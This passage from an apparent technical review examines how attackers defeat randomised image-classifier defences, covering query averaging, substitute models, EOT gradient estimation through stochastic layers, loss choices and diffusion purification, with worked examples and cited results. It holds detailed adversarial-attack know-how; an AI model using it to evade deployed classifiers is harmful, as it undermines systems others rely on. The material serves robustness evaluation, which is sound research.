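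In Dashtbani and colleagues' main adaptive test, Square Attack took up to 1,000 steps and averaged one, five or ten answers per step. Against hidden-layer noise, its success rate rose from 58.9% with one answer to 71.6% with ten. But the number of queries also rose tenfold, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from averaging and how much from the larger budget. Other tests in the paper allow a fairer comparison because they all have a stated limit of 10,000 queries. The table shows Square Attack's success rate by the number of answers averaged per step.

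| Defence | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in hidden activations | 70.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Noise in the input (ν = 0.01) | 89.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Random scaling (factor 0.5 to 1,000) | 43.1% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Averaging ten answers gained the attacker almost nothing on this network, unlike on the VGG19 of Nguyen and colleagues. Averaging 25 helped against all three defences, especially random scaling. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that their defence provides genuine robustness rather than just delaying the attack, because attacks without averaging gained little from more queries. That argument is hard to reconcile with a success rate that rises from 43% to 76% once the attacker averages enough answers.

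In the same comparison, NES, which estimates gradients, succeeded on 84.9% of images against hidden-layer noise without averaging repeated answers, more than Square Attack's 70.9%. This version of NES combined 30 probes for each gradient estimate, which also averages out some of the noise. The size of the probes and the number combined seem to matter more than whether an attack estimates gradients.

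There may be a better attack on random scaling than averaging. The defended model returns the scaled logits, so an attacker can cancel the scale by dividing the top class's lead over the second-highest class by the gap between the highest and lowest logits. For logits of 4, 3 and 0, this ratio is 0.25, and it is still 0.25 if the defender multiplies them by 10 to get 40, 30 and 0. This doesn't work against random draws in a hidden layer, because they don't multiply all the logits by a common factor.

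### Noise that averages out, and bias that doesn't

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that an attacker can average away the variance of a random defence, but not a bias that is the same in every answer. Their deterministic defence keeps the top class but alters the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers points in a different direction from the true one. On ten CIFAR-10 images under Square Attack, the inferred direction was off by 25 to 28 degrees on average. By their theorem, an angle of 27 degrees makes an attacker misjudge about 15% of very small proposed changes to an image, however often the attacker repeats the queries.

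They tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet images with a vision transformer. When Square Attack averaged ten answers, it succeeded on 36% of images against random scaling and 24% against gradient confusion. Another adaptive attack, which reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, reached 30% against gradient confusion. But the ordinary Square Attack had already reached 34% against that defence on the same kind of network, so both adaptive attacks did worse there than the attack they were meant to improve. The two 2026 papers share an author, so neither is an independent check on the other.

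Sampling from a latent posterior adds variance without this kind of bias. If the classifier returns the class probabilities from each draw, their average converges on the mean prediction, which is what the attacker wants to change. But the attacker can introduce a bias by mistake. Many attacks use the logarithm of the probabilities, and Khan and colleagues showed that the average of noisy logarithms differs from the logarithm of the average. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, but the average of the logarithms is −1.20. If the attacker averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, this error shrinks as the number of draws grows.

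Khan and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the output probabilities and attacked with ZOO, which uses tiny probes to estimate the slope for one pixel value at a time. Noise with a variance of only 10<sup>−6</sup> blocked the attack, even when the attacker averaged up to 100 answers. A white-box attacker who averaged over the noise still broke the same defence.

### From added noise to a learned posterior

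Most of these defences add noise of a fixed size or draw from a fixed range, and none of the experiments tests an attack on a VIB or LWTA classifier. The statistics of averaging also apply to these two classifiers, since they require only that each query gets an independent draw, but the measured success rates don't, because they depend on how much the answers vary between draws.

With a learned posterior, that variation depends on the image. The 19,200 queries in the example might be enough at the original image but too many or too few several steps later, when the attacker's changes to the image have altered the standard deviations or the winning probabilities. Even noise of a fixed size can become more disruptive during an attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that as they moved images towards misclassification, the loss's sensitivity to the hidden activations increased relative to its sensitivity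 to the pixels.

Their analysis also assumes that the noise leaves the mean prediction equal to the original network's output. Under that assumption, every adversarial example for the original network is still adversarial for the noisy network, and the noise only makes these examples harder to find. By contrast, the rest of the network trains with a latent layer, and that training could remove some adversarial examples.

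Of the methods Qin and colleagues compared, parametric noise injection is the closest to learned noise, because it trains the amount of noise. Combined with adversarial training, it made Square Attack fail on 61% of CIFAR-10 images. With a different adversarially trained network, the attack failed on 50% of images without noise and on 73% when fixed noise was added to the input. The networks differ too much to isolate the effect of learning the noise, but there is no sign here that learned noise does better than fixed noise.

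### Training a substitute

An attacker can avoid most of the repeated queries by training a substitute model. They submit a varied collection of images to the target classifier, record its outputs, and train their own network to reproduce them. Because they have all the substitute's parameters, they can run PGD on it without querying the target. They then submit the altered images to the target, relying on Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples for one network tend to fool another.

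Randomness in the target does little to stop the substitute from learning. Suppose the target labels an image "cat" on 60% of draws, and the substitute gives "cat" a probability of *s*. The substitute's average training loss on this image is

$$-0.6\log s - 0.4\log(1-s),$$

which is lowest at *s* = 0.6. The attacker need not submit any image twice, because the random errors tend to cancel across similar images. The 38,400 queries that settled a single comparison between two images could instead label 38,400 different images, and CIFAR-10's whole training set has only 50,000. Learning from labels gives the attacker the share of draws on which each class wins. If the target returns probabilities, the substitute can learn the mean prediction instead.

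The hard part is transferring an attack from the substitute to the target. Nguyen and colleagues note that success varies a lot with how the attacker trains the substitute, and Qin and colleagues point out that attackers often can't obtain the target's training data. Both papers leave transferred attacks to future work. Khan and colleagues concede that adding noise to the outputs doesn't address these attacks, and expect that a defence will require changes to how people train and design models. Random logit scaling offers no protection because it never changes the top class, so an image that fools the undefended network fools the defended one on every draw. A classifier with a latent layer trains differently, so fewer adversarial examples might transfer to it from an ordinary substitute, but an attacker who knows the design can give the substitute a latent layer too.

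## How does an attack compute gradients through random activations?

Attackers need a gradient to run PGD, whether they have the classifier's own parameters or only a substitute's. Following that gradient has to raise the loss on activations the classifier has not sampled yet.

### Averaging over draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the unknown draw with an average over all possible draws. Let θ stand for the network's random values and *p*(θ) for their probability density, and suppose for now that the image has no influence on this density. The gradient of the average loss is then

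$$\nabla_x \int p(\theta)\,L(f(x,\theta),y)\,d\theta=\int p(\theta)\,\nabla_x L(f(x,\theta),y)\,d\theta\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla_x L(f(x,\theta_s),y).$$

The gradient can move inside the integral because *p*(θ) does not contain *x*. What remains is an average of ordinary gradients, which the attacker can estimate from *S* draws. For an image *x* with correct class *y* and an allowed distance ε, the attack goes as follows:

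1. Start from a random point within ε of *x*.
2. Make *S* fresh draws of the network's random values.
3. For each draw, run the network on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Average the *S* gradients.
5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction given by the sign of its average gradient.
6. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, return it to the nearest permitted value.
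7. Repeat from step 2 until the attack has taken *T* steps, then test the final image on new draws.

With *S* = 1 this is ordinary PGD. Averaging more draws makes the sign of the gradient more reliable. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, an average of ten draws 62%, and an average of 100 draws 84%.

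An attacker who takes few draws per step can partly compensate by taking more steps. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) explains this with a standard result from optimisation. If the gradient estimates have standard deviation σ, the error remaining after *T* steps is roughly proportional to 1/*T* + σ/√*T*. Averaging *S* draws per step divides σ by √*S*, so quadrupling either the draws or the steps halves the second term. The result assumes a smooth loss with a single peak, but a network's loss has many, so the formula is only a rough guide.

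### When the image changes the odds

The derivation of EOT assumed that the image does not affect the distribution of the random values. In a latent layer it does, because the layer draws its activations *z* from *q*(*z*|*x*). Writing ℓ(*x*, *z*) for the loss on one draw, the gradient now has two parts:

$$\nabla_x \int q(z|x)\,\ell(x,z)\,dz=\int q(z|x)\,\nabla_x \ell(x,z)\,dz+\int \ell(x,z)\,\nabla_x q(z|x)\,dz.$$

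The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the image has two parts. The first measures how the loss changes with the image when the outcome of each draw stays the same. The second measures how changing the image changes the probability of high-loss draws. An attacker who averages gradients without differentiating through the sampling probabilities gets only the first part, however many draws they use.

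A small LWTA block shows how badly this can go. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from a trained network. The block has two units with responses (3, 2), so their winning probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The next layer multiplies the first unit's output by 1 and the second's by 4. The result is 3 if the first unit wins and 8 if the second wins, with a mean of

$$0.731\times 3+0.269\times 8=4.345.$$

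Suppose this number is the score of a wrong class, which the attacker wants to raise. If the attacker holds the winner fixed, raising the first response by a small amount raises the result by the same amount whenever the first unit wins and does nothing otherwise. The gradient for the first response is therefore +0.731. But raising that response also makes the first unit win more often, and each extra win replaces an 8 with a 3. The winning probability grows at a rate of 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so the full gradient is

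$$0.731+(3-8)\times 0.197\approx -0.252.$$

The incomplete attack changes the first response in the wrong direction. Raising the response from 3 to 3.1 lowers the mean from 4.345 to 4.324, while lowering it to 2.9 raises the mean to 4.374.

This mistake is easy to make because standard software does it by default. A hard choice of winner has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so automatic differentiation treats the winner as a constant and returns +0.731 without warning. The same mistake would be obvious in a VIB classifier, because all the information about the image reaches the decoder through the sampled activations, and holding them fixed would leave no gradient.

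It is hard to say how often the missing part of the gradient determines whether an attack succeeds in practice. The probabilities in stochastic activation pruning also depend on the image, but Athalye and colleagues do not say whether their successful attack computed gradients through those probabilities.

### Estimating the full gradient

Reparameterisation fully solves the problem for a Gaussian layer. The only remaining random value is the noise, which does not depend on the image, so EOT applies as derived and the gradient passes through both the mean μ and the standard deviation. The gradient estimate is unbiased and usually has low variance. In the simplest case, where the decoder outputs the activation itself, the gradient with respect to μ is exactly 1 on every draw.

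The score-function estimator works for any distribution whose probabilities the attacker can differentiate. Since ∇*q* = *q*∇log *q*, the second part of the gradient is also an average over draws:

$$\int \ell(x,z)\,\nabla_x q(z|x)\,dz=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\ell(x,z)\,\nabla_x\log q(z|x)\big].$$

The score-function estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy. In the earlier Gaussian case, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate of the gradient with respect to μ has the correct average of 1 but a standard deviation of 3.3. If the layer's standard deviation falls to 0.05, the estimate's standard deviation rises to 30.

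Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, tried this kind of estimator on randomised smoothing. It is useful to an attacker because it doesn't require differentiating the network and works even if the network returns only a label. In their experiments the attack was weak, and they suspect the estimator's variance was too high.

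In the LWTA block, the score-function estimate is 1.81 when the first unit wins and −5.85 when the second wins. Its expected value is the correct gradient, −0.252, but an attacker would need about 730 draws for the average to be two standard errors from zero. Subtracting the mean output of 4.345 from each output before multiplying by the gradient of the log-probability reduces this to about 140 draws. The estimate stays unbiased because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero.

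For one block, the attacker could compute both outcomes instead of sampling. But a layer with 1,024 such blocks has 2<sup>1024</sup> combinations of winners, which is too many to compute. In the score-function estimate for any one block, the effect of all the other blocks on the loss adds noise.

With Gumbel-softmax, the attacker averages the gradients of relaxed draws instead of hard ones, which reduces variance but loses some accuracy. The table compares the methods on the block, where the correct gradient is −0.252. The last column shows how many draws the attacker must average before the estimate's mean is two standard errors from zero.

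| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation of one draw | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner held fixed | +0.731 | 0.44 | never correct |
| Score function | −0.252 | 3.39 | 730 |
| Score function, mean output subtracted | −0.252 | 1.47 | 140 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | −0.093 | 0.57 | 150 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.67 | −0.169 | 0.83 | 95 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | −0.251 | 2.79 | 500 |

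At a temperature of 0.67, which Panousis and colleagues used, the estimate is a third too small but needs the fewest draws. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so an error in size does little harm if it is similar across pixels. But the bias can also change the sign. If the second unit's weight is 3.5 instead of 4, the correct gradient is −0.055, but at a temperature of 1 the relaxed gradient averages +0.058. More draws would only make the attacker more confident in the wrong direction. An evaluator who uses this estimator on a categorical layer should try several temperatures.

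The attacker must also decide whether to relax the choice when computing both the network's output and the gradient, or only the gradient. For any operation without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues favour using an approximation only for the gradient, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They found that attacks that also used the approximation to compute the output were either many times less effective or completely ineffective.

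A poor approximation of the gradient can still make a fragile network look robust. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on Barrage of Random Transforms, a defence that applies ten randomly chosen changes, such as blurs and crops, to each image. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ε at 16/255, and restricted the defence to changes that have a derivative. Robust accuracy was 26% when the attack used exact gradients, but 65% when it used gradients from small networks trained to imitate each change, which is how the defence's designers had tested it. Even ignoring the changes when computing the gradient made a stronger attack than using the imitation networks, with robust accuracy at 41%.

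### Averaging losses or averaging predictions

So far the attack has raised the average of the losses. A classifier that answers with its mean prediction calls for something slightly different, because the attacker needs to raise the loss of the average:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}-\log p_s \qquad\text{versus}\qquad -\log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}p_s\Big),$$

where *p*<sub>*s*</sub> is the probability of the correct class on draw *s*.

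Suppose a two-class model has two equally likely draws, and the correct class has probability *p* = 0.9 on the first and *p* = 0.1 on the second. Suppose also that a change to the image moves the logits equally on both. The slope of −log *p* with respect to the correct class's lead in logits has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.1 on the first draw and 0.9 on the second. Averaging the losses puts nine times as much weight on the second draw, which the attacker has already fooled. If the attack instead averages the probabilities and then takes the loss, each draw's weight is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for both.

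The difference can lead the attacker to choose the wrong change. Suppose one change to the image would lower the correct class's probability on the second draw from 0.1 to 0.001, and another would lower it on the first draw from 0.9 to 0.6. The first change would raise the average loss from 1.20 to 3.51, and the second would raise it only to 1.41, so an attacker who averages losses would pick the first change. But the second change would lower the mean probability of the correct class further, to 0.35 rather than 0.45.

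Salman and colleagues describe the averaged loss as the wrong objective for a smoothed classifier, because an attack that uses it searches for an image that fools the underlying network despite the noise. Earlier researchers had used it and found their attacks ineffective. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), which also reports errors in published evaluations of Bayesian networks, likewise recommends the loss of the expected prediction. An evaluator who reports using EOT may have used either loss, since Feng and colleagues apply the name to the loss of the mean prediction and Sitawarin and colleagues apply it to the mean of the losses.

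A small drawback of the loss of the mean is that its logarithm biases the gradient when the number of draws is finite, though the bias disappears as the number of draws grows. Salman and colleagues got their strongest attacks with this loss and saw little improvement beyond 128 draws.

It also gives little weight to draws on which the classifier is very confident. If the correct class has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.1 on two draws, the weights are about 0.01 and 0.09, so the attack does little to change the draw that keeps the prediction correct. Sitawarin and colleagues avoid this by averaging the logits and raising the highest wrong-class logit relative to the correct one, which weights every draw equally. This objective also matches how the LWTA networks of Panousis and colleagues classify, because they average logits too.

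Sitawarin and colleagues compared all three objectives on a random-transformation defence that they had tuned for robustness on Imagenette. With ten draws and 800 steps, robust accuracy was 71.7% when they averaged losses, 65.1% when they averaged probabilities and 58.3% when they averaged logits. The 71.7% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, because that attack also chose a new order of transformations for every draw, while the others kept the order fixed within each step. In a separate test, fixing the order reduced robust accuracy under averaged losses from 70.8% to 51.4%, a larger drop than any change of objective produced. The experiment supports averaging logits over averaging probabilities, but the argument against averaging losses is mainly mathematical.

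### How many draws to average

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) measured how an attack on their defence improves with more draws. DRIFT passes each image through one of four small learned filters, chosen at random, and then to an ordinary classifier. They train the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which should make averaging harder. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer, by the number of draws per step.

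| ε | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

More draws strengthened the attack at every distance, and at 4/255 and 8/255 accuracy still fell by about six points between 10 and 20 draws. Guesmi and Shafique's main results use only five draws. They report 56.7% accuracy for this network at 4/255, about 18 points higher than in their own supplementary test. The measurements are somewhat noisy, since the 82.0% in the table is higher than the network's 80.5% accuracy on unaltered images.

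Twenty draws is probably not the limit either. With four equally likely filters, five random draws miss any given filter 24% of the time. An attacker could instead run all four filters at every step and compute the average exactly, with less computation than five draws. An attacker can't do this for a latent layer, which has far too many possible draws.

Each draw requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the computation an attack needs is proportional to the number of draws per step times the number of steps. Guesmi and Shafique's standard attack takes 40 steps, which means 200 gradient computations per image with five draws per step and 800 with 20. The attacker can process the draws within a step in parallel, but has to take the steps one after another. Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps with ten draws each before accuracy levelled off. That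 is over 10,000 gradients per image, and they tested on 1,000 images.

Defenders have sometimes treated this extra computation as protection. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the random resizing defence, dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues then carried it out with EOT. They argue that evaluators should not arbitrarily limit an attacker's computing power, since taking ten seconds to break instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

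Momentum makes better use of the same draws by keeping a running average of the gradients from earlier steps. The best attack by Sitawarin and colleagues combines averaged logits, several running averages at once and a technique that gives more weight to gradients passing through a network's shortcut connections. It reduced robust accuracy on Imagenette to 6.3%, compared with 70.8% under their baseline attack, which averaged losses. The running averages alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two techniques without momentum reduced it only to 51%. On CIFAR-10, the full attack lowered accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%.

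Standard tools may not include any of this. On Imagenette, the "rand" version of AutoAttack averaged 20 draws and left robust accuracy at 88.6%, almost the same as the 89.0% without an attack. Sitawarin and colleagues say one reason is that AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image once the classifier misclassifies it on a single draw. Stopping then makes sense for a deterministic network, but when activations are random, an image that fools one draw may not fool the next.

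### What more draws cannot fix

Averaging over draws reduces the noise in a gradient, but it doesn't help when the gradient is nearly zero in every draw. If the correct class leads by 20 logits, the slope of −log *p* is about two billionths, and averaging a thousand such draws still gives about two billionths. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a tiny gradient can still be useful unless the computer rounds it to zero, as happened with the overconfident CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein described. A loss based on the gap between logits avoids this problem because its slope doesn't shrink as the lead grows.

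Winning probabilities can saturate as well. In an LWTA block with responses (12, 0), the second unit wins about six times in a million draws, so an attacker who averages 20 or even 1,000 draws will almost never see it win. Both the estimated and the true gradient through the winning probabilities are close to zero, so the attacker can't tell from either that a larger change to the image could make the two responses equal.

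A loss can also be so uneven that the exact gradient at one image is a poor guide to how the loss changes around nearby images. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) found this unevenness in several random defences, even after averaging over draws. At each step, their attack makes 16 slightly noisy copies of the current image and averages the gradients over the copies and over 16 draws for each copy.

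One network that Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked adds learned Gaussian noise to its second-to-last layer, a design based on VIB. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 46.6% after ten steps of PGD with a single draw. Averaging only the draws lowered this to 39.5%, averaging only the copies to 39.7%, and doing both to 21.3%. The comparison favours the combination, which takes 256 gradients per step instead of 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried up to 32 draws without copies, and 32 copies without extra draws. Neither matched the combination, but they did not try either method with the full 256 gradients per step.

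The advantage of using noisy copies also depends on how long the attack runs. After 100 steps, PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 13.9% without the copies and 12.5% with them, so there the copies mainly saved steps. Against another defence designed by the same group, which uses correlated noise, the copies still helped substantially after 100 steps, lowering accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6%.

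## How much protection comes from draws the attacker cannot foresee?

An attacker can compute an accurate gradient by averaging over enough draws, but must still choose an altered image before the classifier makes its next draws. Däubener and Fischer worked out how much this hinders the attacker.

### One set of draws for the attack, another for the answer

The attacker computes a change δ to the image using one set of draws, but the classifier uses another set when it answers, and δ may do little harm there.

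Däubener and Fischer begin with a classifier whose class scores are linear functions of the pixels on every draw. On the classifier's own draws, let *m* be the correct class's lead over a wrong class, let *g* be the gradient that shows how to shrink this lead fastest, and let α be the angle between *g* and δ. Suppose the unaltered image gets the right answer on both sets of draws. The altered image then gets the right answer if and only if every wrong class either has an angle of 90° or more, or satisfies

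$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\|g\|_2\cos\alpha}.$$

The double bars denote straight-line length, so the limit applies to the total size of the change, not to each pixel separately. The right-hand side is how far the image must move in the attacker's direction for the wrong class's score to equal the correct class's.

Suppose the lead is 0.6 and the gradient has length 2. An attacker who moves along the gradient needs a change of length 0.3. An attacker who moves in a direction 60° away from it needs a change of length 0.6, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. If the limit on the change's length is 0.4, only the first attack succeeds.

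A large lead and a short gradient protect any network, random or not. The angle between the attacker's gradient and the classifier's matters only when they use different draws. The gradient on each draw is a mean gradient plus a random deviation, and with thousands of pixels, two independent deviations are usually almost perpendicular. So the angle should grow as the gradient varies more between draws, and shrink as the mean gradient gets longer. Däubener and Fischer could not prove this in general, but a simulation with random vectors in 1,000 dimensions agreed with it.

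Because real networks are not linear, Däubener and Fischer also prove a condition for smoothly curved scores, but it guarantees very little. They tested both conditions on 100 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The share of images that met the smooth condition fell towards zero as the attack changed the images more, while the linear condition predicted the measured accuracy well for small changes.

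The linear approximation fits Gaussian latent layers better than LWTA layers, where a small change to the image can switch which unit wins even when nothing in the gradient indicates that it will.

### What extra draws do for each side

Suppose the mean gradient has a squared length of 1, and the gradient varies between draws with a total variance of 10, summed over all pixels. Let *g*<sub>A</sub> be the attacker's average gradient over *S* draws, and *g*<sub>I</sub> the classifier's gradient when it answers. For each unit of length the attacker moves, the correct class's lead shrinks on average by about

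$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_I\cdot\frac{g_A}{\|g_A\|_2}\right]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+10/S}}.$$

This is about 0.30 with one attack draw, 0.71 with ten and 0.95 with 100. The approximation replaces the random length of the attacker's gradient with a typical length, and it covers only a single step on a linear classifier.

The number of draws the classifier makes does not appear in the formula because its two effects on the attack cancel out. Extra draws make the classifier's gradient more predictable, which reduces the angle and helps the attacker, but they also average out the deviations, which shortens the gradient and hurts the attacker. The table shows this cancellation for an attacker who uses 100 draws.

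| Draws per answer | Length of the classifier's gradient | Cosine of the angle | Progress per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker can reduce the effect of randomness with more draws but never remove it, because the classifier's own draws remain random. This is true of the angle, but whether the remaining randomness protects the classifier depends on what we compare it with. In the example, an attacker with unlimited draws makes a progress of 1 per unit step, while one who knew the classifier's single draw in advance would make 3.32. However, 1 is also the most any attacker could achieve against the exact mean prediction. In the linear case, then, a classifier that answers from one random draw is no harder to attack, on average, than a deterministic one that always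 returns the mean prediction.

Experiments by Däubener and Fischer confirm that more attack draws make the attack stronger. They used small networks on FashionMNIST and larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with randomness in the weights, in the input or from dropout, which switches off random activations. None had a learned latent layer. As the number of attack draws rose from 1 to 100, accuracy fell on every network, both with a single gradient step and with 100 steps of PGD. The cosine also rose but stayed below 1.

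Däubener and Fischer also compared networks whose predictions vary by different amounts. On FashionMNIST, a Bayesian network kept 36.5% accuracy under an attack with 100 draws. A more variable network with the same architecture but a different training objective kept 48.0%. Unpredictability probably explains little of this gap. Estimated roughly from the reported averages, the gradient's total variance is about 3 times the squared length of the mean gradient for the first network and 28 times for the second. By the approximation above, an attacker with 100 draws should make about 99% of the possible progress against the first and 88% against the second. They also note that both networks gave very confident predictions, which can weaken an attack that uses the usual loss.

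As a test of the claim about draws per answer, the next table shows accuracy with 1 draw and with 100 when the attacker always uses 100.

| Source of randomness | Unaltered images, 1 draw | Unaltered images, 100 draws | Attacked images, 1 draw | Attacked images, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Bayesian) | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Weights (more variable) | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
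| Input noise (variance 0.1) | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout (rate 0.6, CIFAR-10) | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

Averaging barely changed accuracy under attack, except in the more variable network, where it rose by 3.3 points. But that network also became more accurate on unaltered images, and its accuracy under attack stayed at 56% of its accuracy on those images. Averaging therefore seems to have corrected ordinary mistakes without making the network harder to attack.

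### Diffusion purification

Researchers have studied unpredictability most closely in diffusion purification, which puts a random denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The defense adds noise to the submitted image, then uses the diffusion model to remove it over many steps, often adding a little fresh noise at each one. The classifier receives the result. The designers hoped this would remove the attacker's change.

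Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022 and claimed a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They approximated the gradient because computing it exactly through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Later evaluators ran PGD with EOT on better gradients and measured lower robust accuracy. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite two such evaluations that measured 46.84% and 45.83%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured 45.69% on 510 images, with 100 steps and 20 draws per step. They save the intermediate images and the noise, then work backwards, recomputing one denoising step at a time. This gives the exact gradient with memory use that does not grow with the number of denoising steps, but it takes about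 twice as long.

These attackers knew everything except the noise. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested attackers who knew the noise too. They built a smaller purifier based on DiffPure's design and told the attacker the exact random numbers the purifier would use for the initial noise, the denoising steps, or both.

| What the attacker knows besides the parameters | Robust accuracy |
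|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Even when the attacker knows one source of noise, the other hides much of the best direction of attack. The 16.80% is best compared with the 47.27%, which comes from the same network and the same number of attack steps. It is not a correction of the original 70.64%, because that figure is for DiffPure, a different purifier.

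Liu and Wei found a similar drop in a similar test. Their purifier's robust accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed noise. On ImageNet, with a different attack and a distance of 4/255, fixing the noise lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

Liu and Wei also found that the purifier does not restore the original image. An attacker's change had a length of about 1.1, but after purification the image was 3.6 away from the original. Most of this distance came from the purifier's own noise, which caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the image did. When they held the noise fixed, the purifier shrank a cloud of nearby images from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24.

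That shrinkage protects the classifier even when the attacker knows the noise, because only a fraction of a change to the input remains after purification. The more steps of noise the purifier adds and removes, the more it shrinks changes. With 10 steps, random changes kept 55% of their size, and robust accuracy with fixed noise was 0.1%. With 150 steps, they kept 20%, and robust accuracy was 35.3%.

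### Is the rest protection or gradient masking?

Liu and Wei split a random classifier's measured robustness into two parts:

$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness with fixed noise} + \text{residual}.$$

For their purifier, the first part is 23.7 percentage points, and the residual under EOT is the remaining 35.6. They attribute the residual to gradient masking and call only the first part genuine. Liu and colleagues, however, conclude from almost the same evidence that the randomness is a real source of robustness, and they recommend that designers increase it.

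A small example shows what they disagree about. Suppose a classifier has two equally likely draws. Brightening a certain patch of the image fools it on the first draw, and darkening the patch fools it on the second. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who must guess succeeds half the time. If no other change does better, a cleverer algorithm won't help, and the remaining 50% is real protection as long as the draws are fresh and secret. Now suppose that altering a different patch fools the classifier on both draws, but the attack misses it. The measured robust accuracy is still 50%, but all of it is due to gradient masking.

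In general, let *e*(*x*′, θ) be 1 if the classifier gets the altered image *x*′ wrong on draw θ, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_{x'}e(x',\theta)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{x'}\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[e(x',\theta)\big].$$

The left side is the error rate that the best attacker achieves when they know each draw before choosing the image. The right side is the highest error rate any attacker can achieve without knowing the draw. The gap between the two is the protection that comes from keeping the draws secret. A practical attack that lacks this knowledge may fall short of the right side, and that shortfall is masking. The residual contains both the protection from secrecy and the masking, and measuring it does not separate them.

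Liu and Wei's main evidence for masking is that EOT points in the wrong direction. The change it produced had an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the change they computed for one known set of noise values. The changes for two different sets of noise values had a cosine similarity of 0.08. Liu and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack because the attacker optimises against an average of many purifiers and then faces a single one.

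But even a perfect average should have a low cosine with the best direction for any one draw. If the linear picture held, a cosine of 0.08 between two single draws would mean that the gradient's total variance was about 11 times its squared mean length, close to the ratio in the earlier example. An attack averaged over unlimited draws would then reach a cosine of only about √0.082, or 0.29, with that best direction. This estimate is crude because the measured changes come from many steps of PGD, not single gradients. Still, it suggests that an attacker could raise the cosine somewhat above 0.17 by averaging more draws, but could not come close to 1 without knowing the noise.

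Liu and Wei also propose a geometric model in which an altered image fools the network if the change goes far enough in one direction, whatever it does in the others. They tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a classifier without a purifier, gradually turning random changes towards the one PGD had found. Accuracy usually dropped abruptly at some angle, as the model predicts. In the purifier, the residual also shrank as the cosine with the known-noise attack rose. They did not measure cosines between 0.2 and 1, so nobody knows how quickly robustness would fall if a better attack raised the cosine to 0.3.

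Liu and colleagues support the opposite reading with an experiment in which the attacker knew 128 sets of noise values and attacked them all at once. The resulting change raised the loss much less than a change aimed at a single known set. Because the attacker already knew the noise values, Liu and colleagues doubt that any one direction is harmful on every draw. However, the experiment used a single gradient step on 128 images, and a longer attack might have found a change that works on most of the draws.

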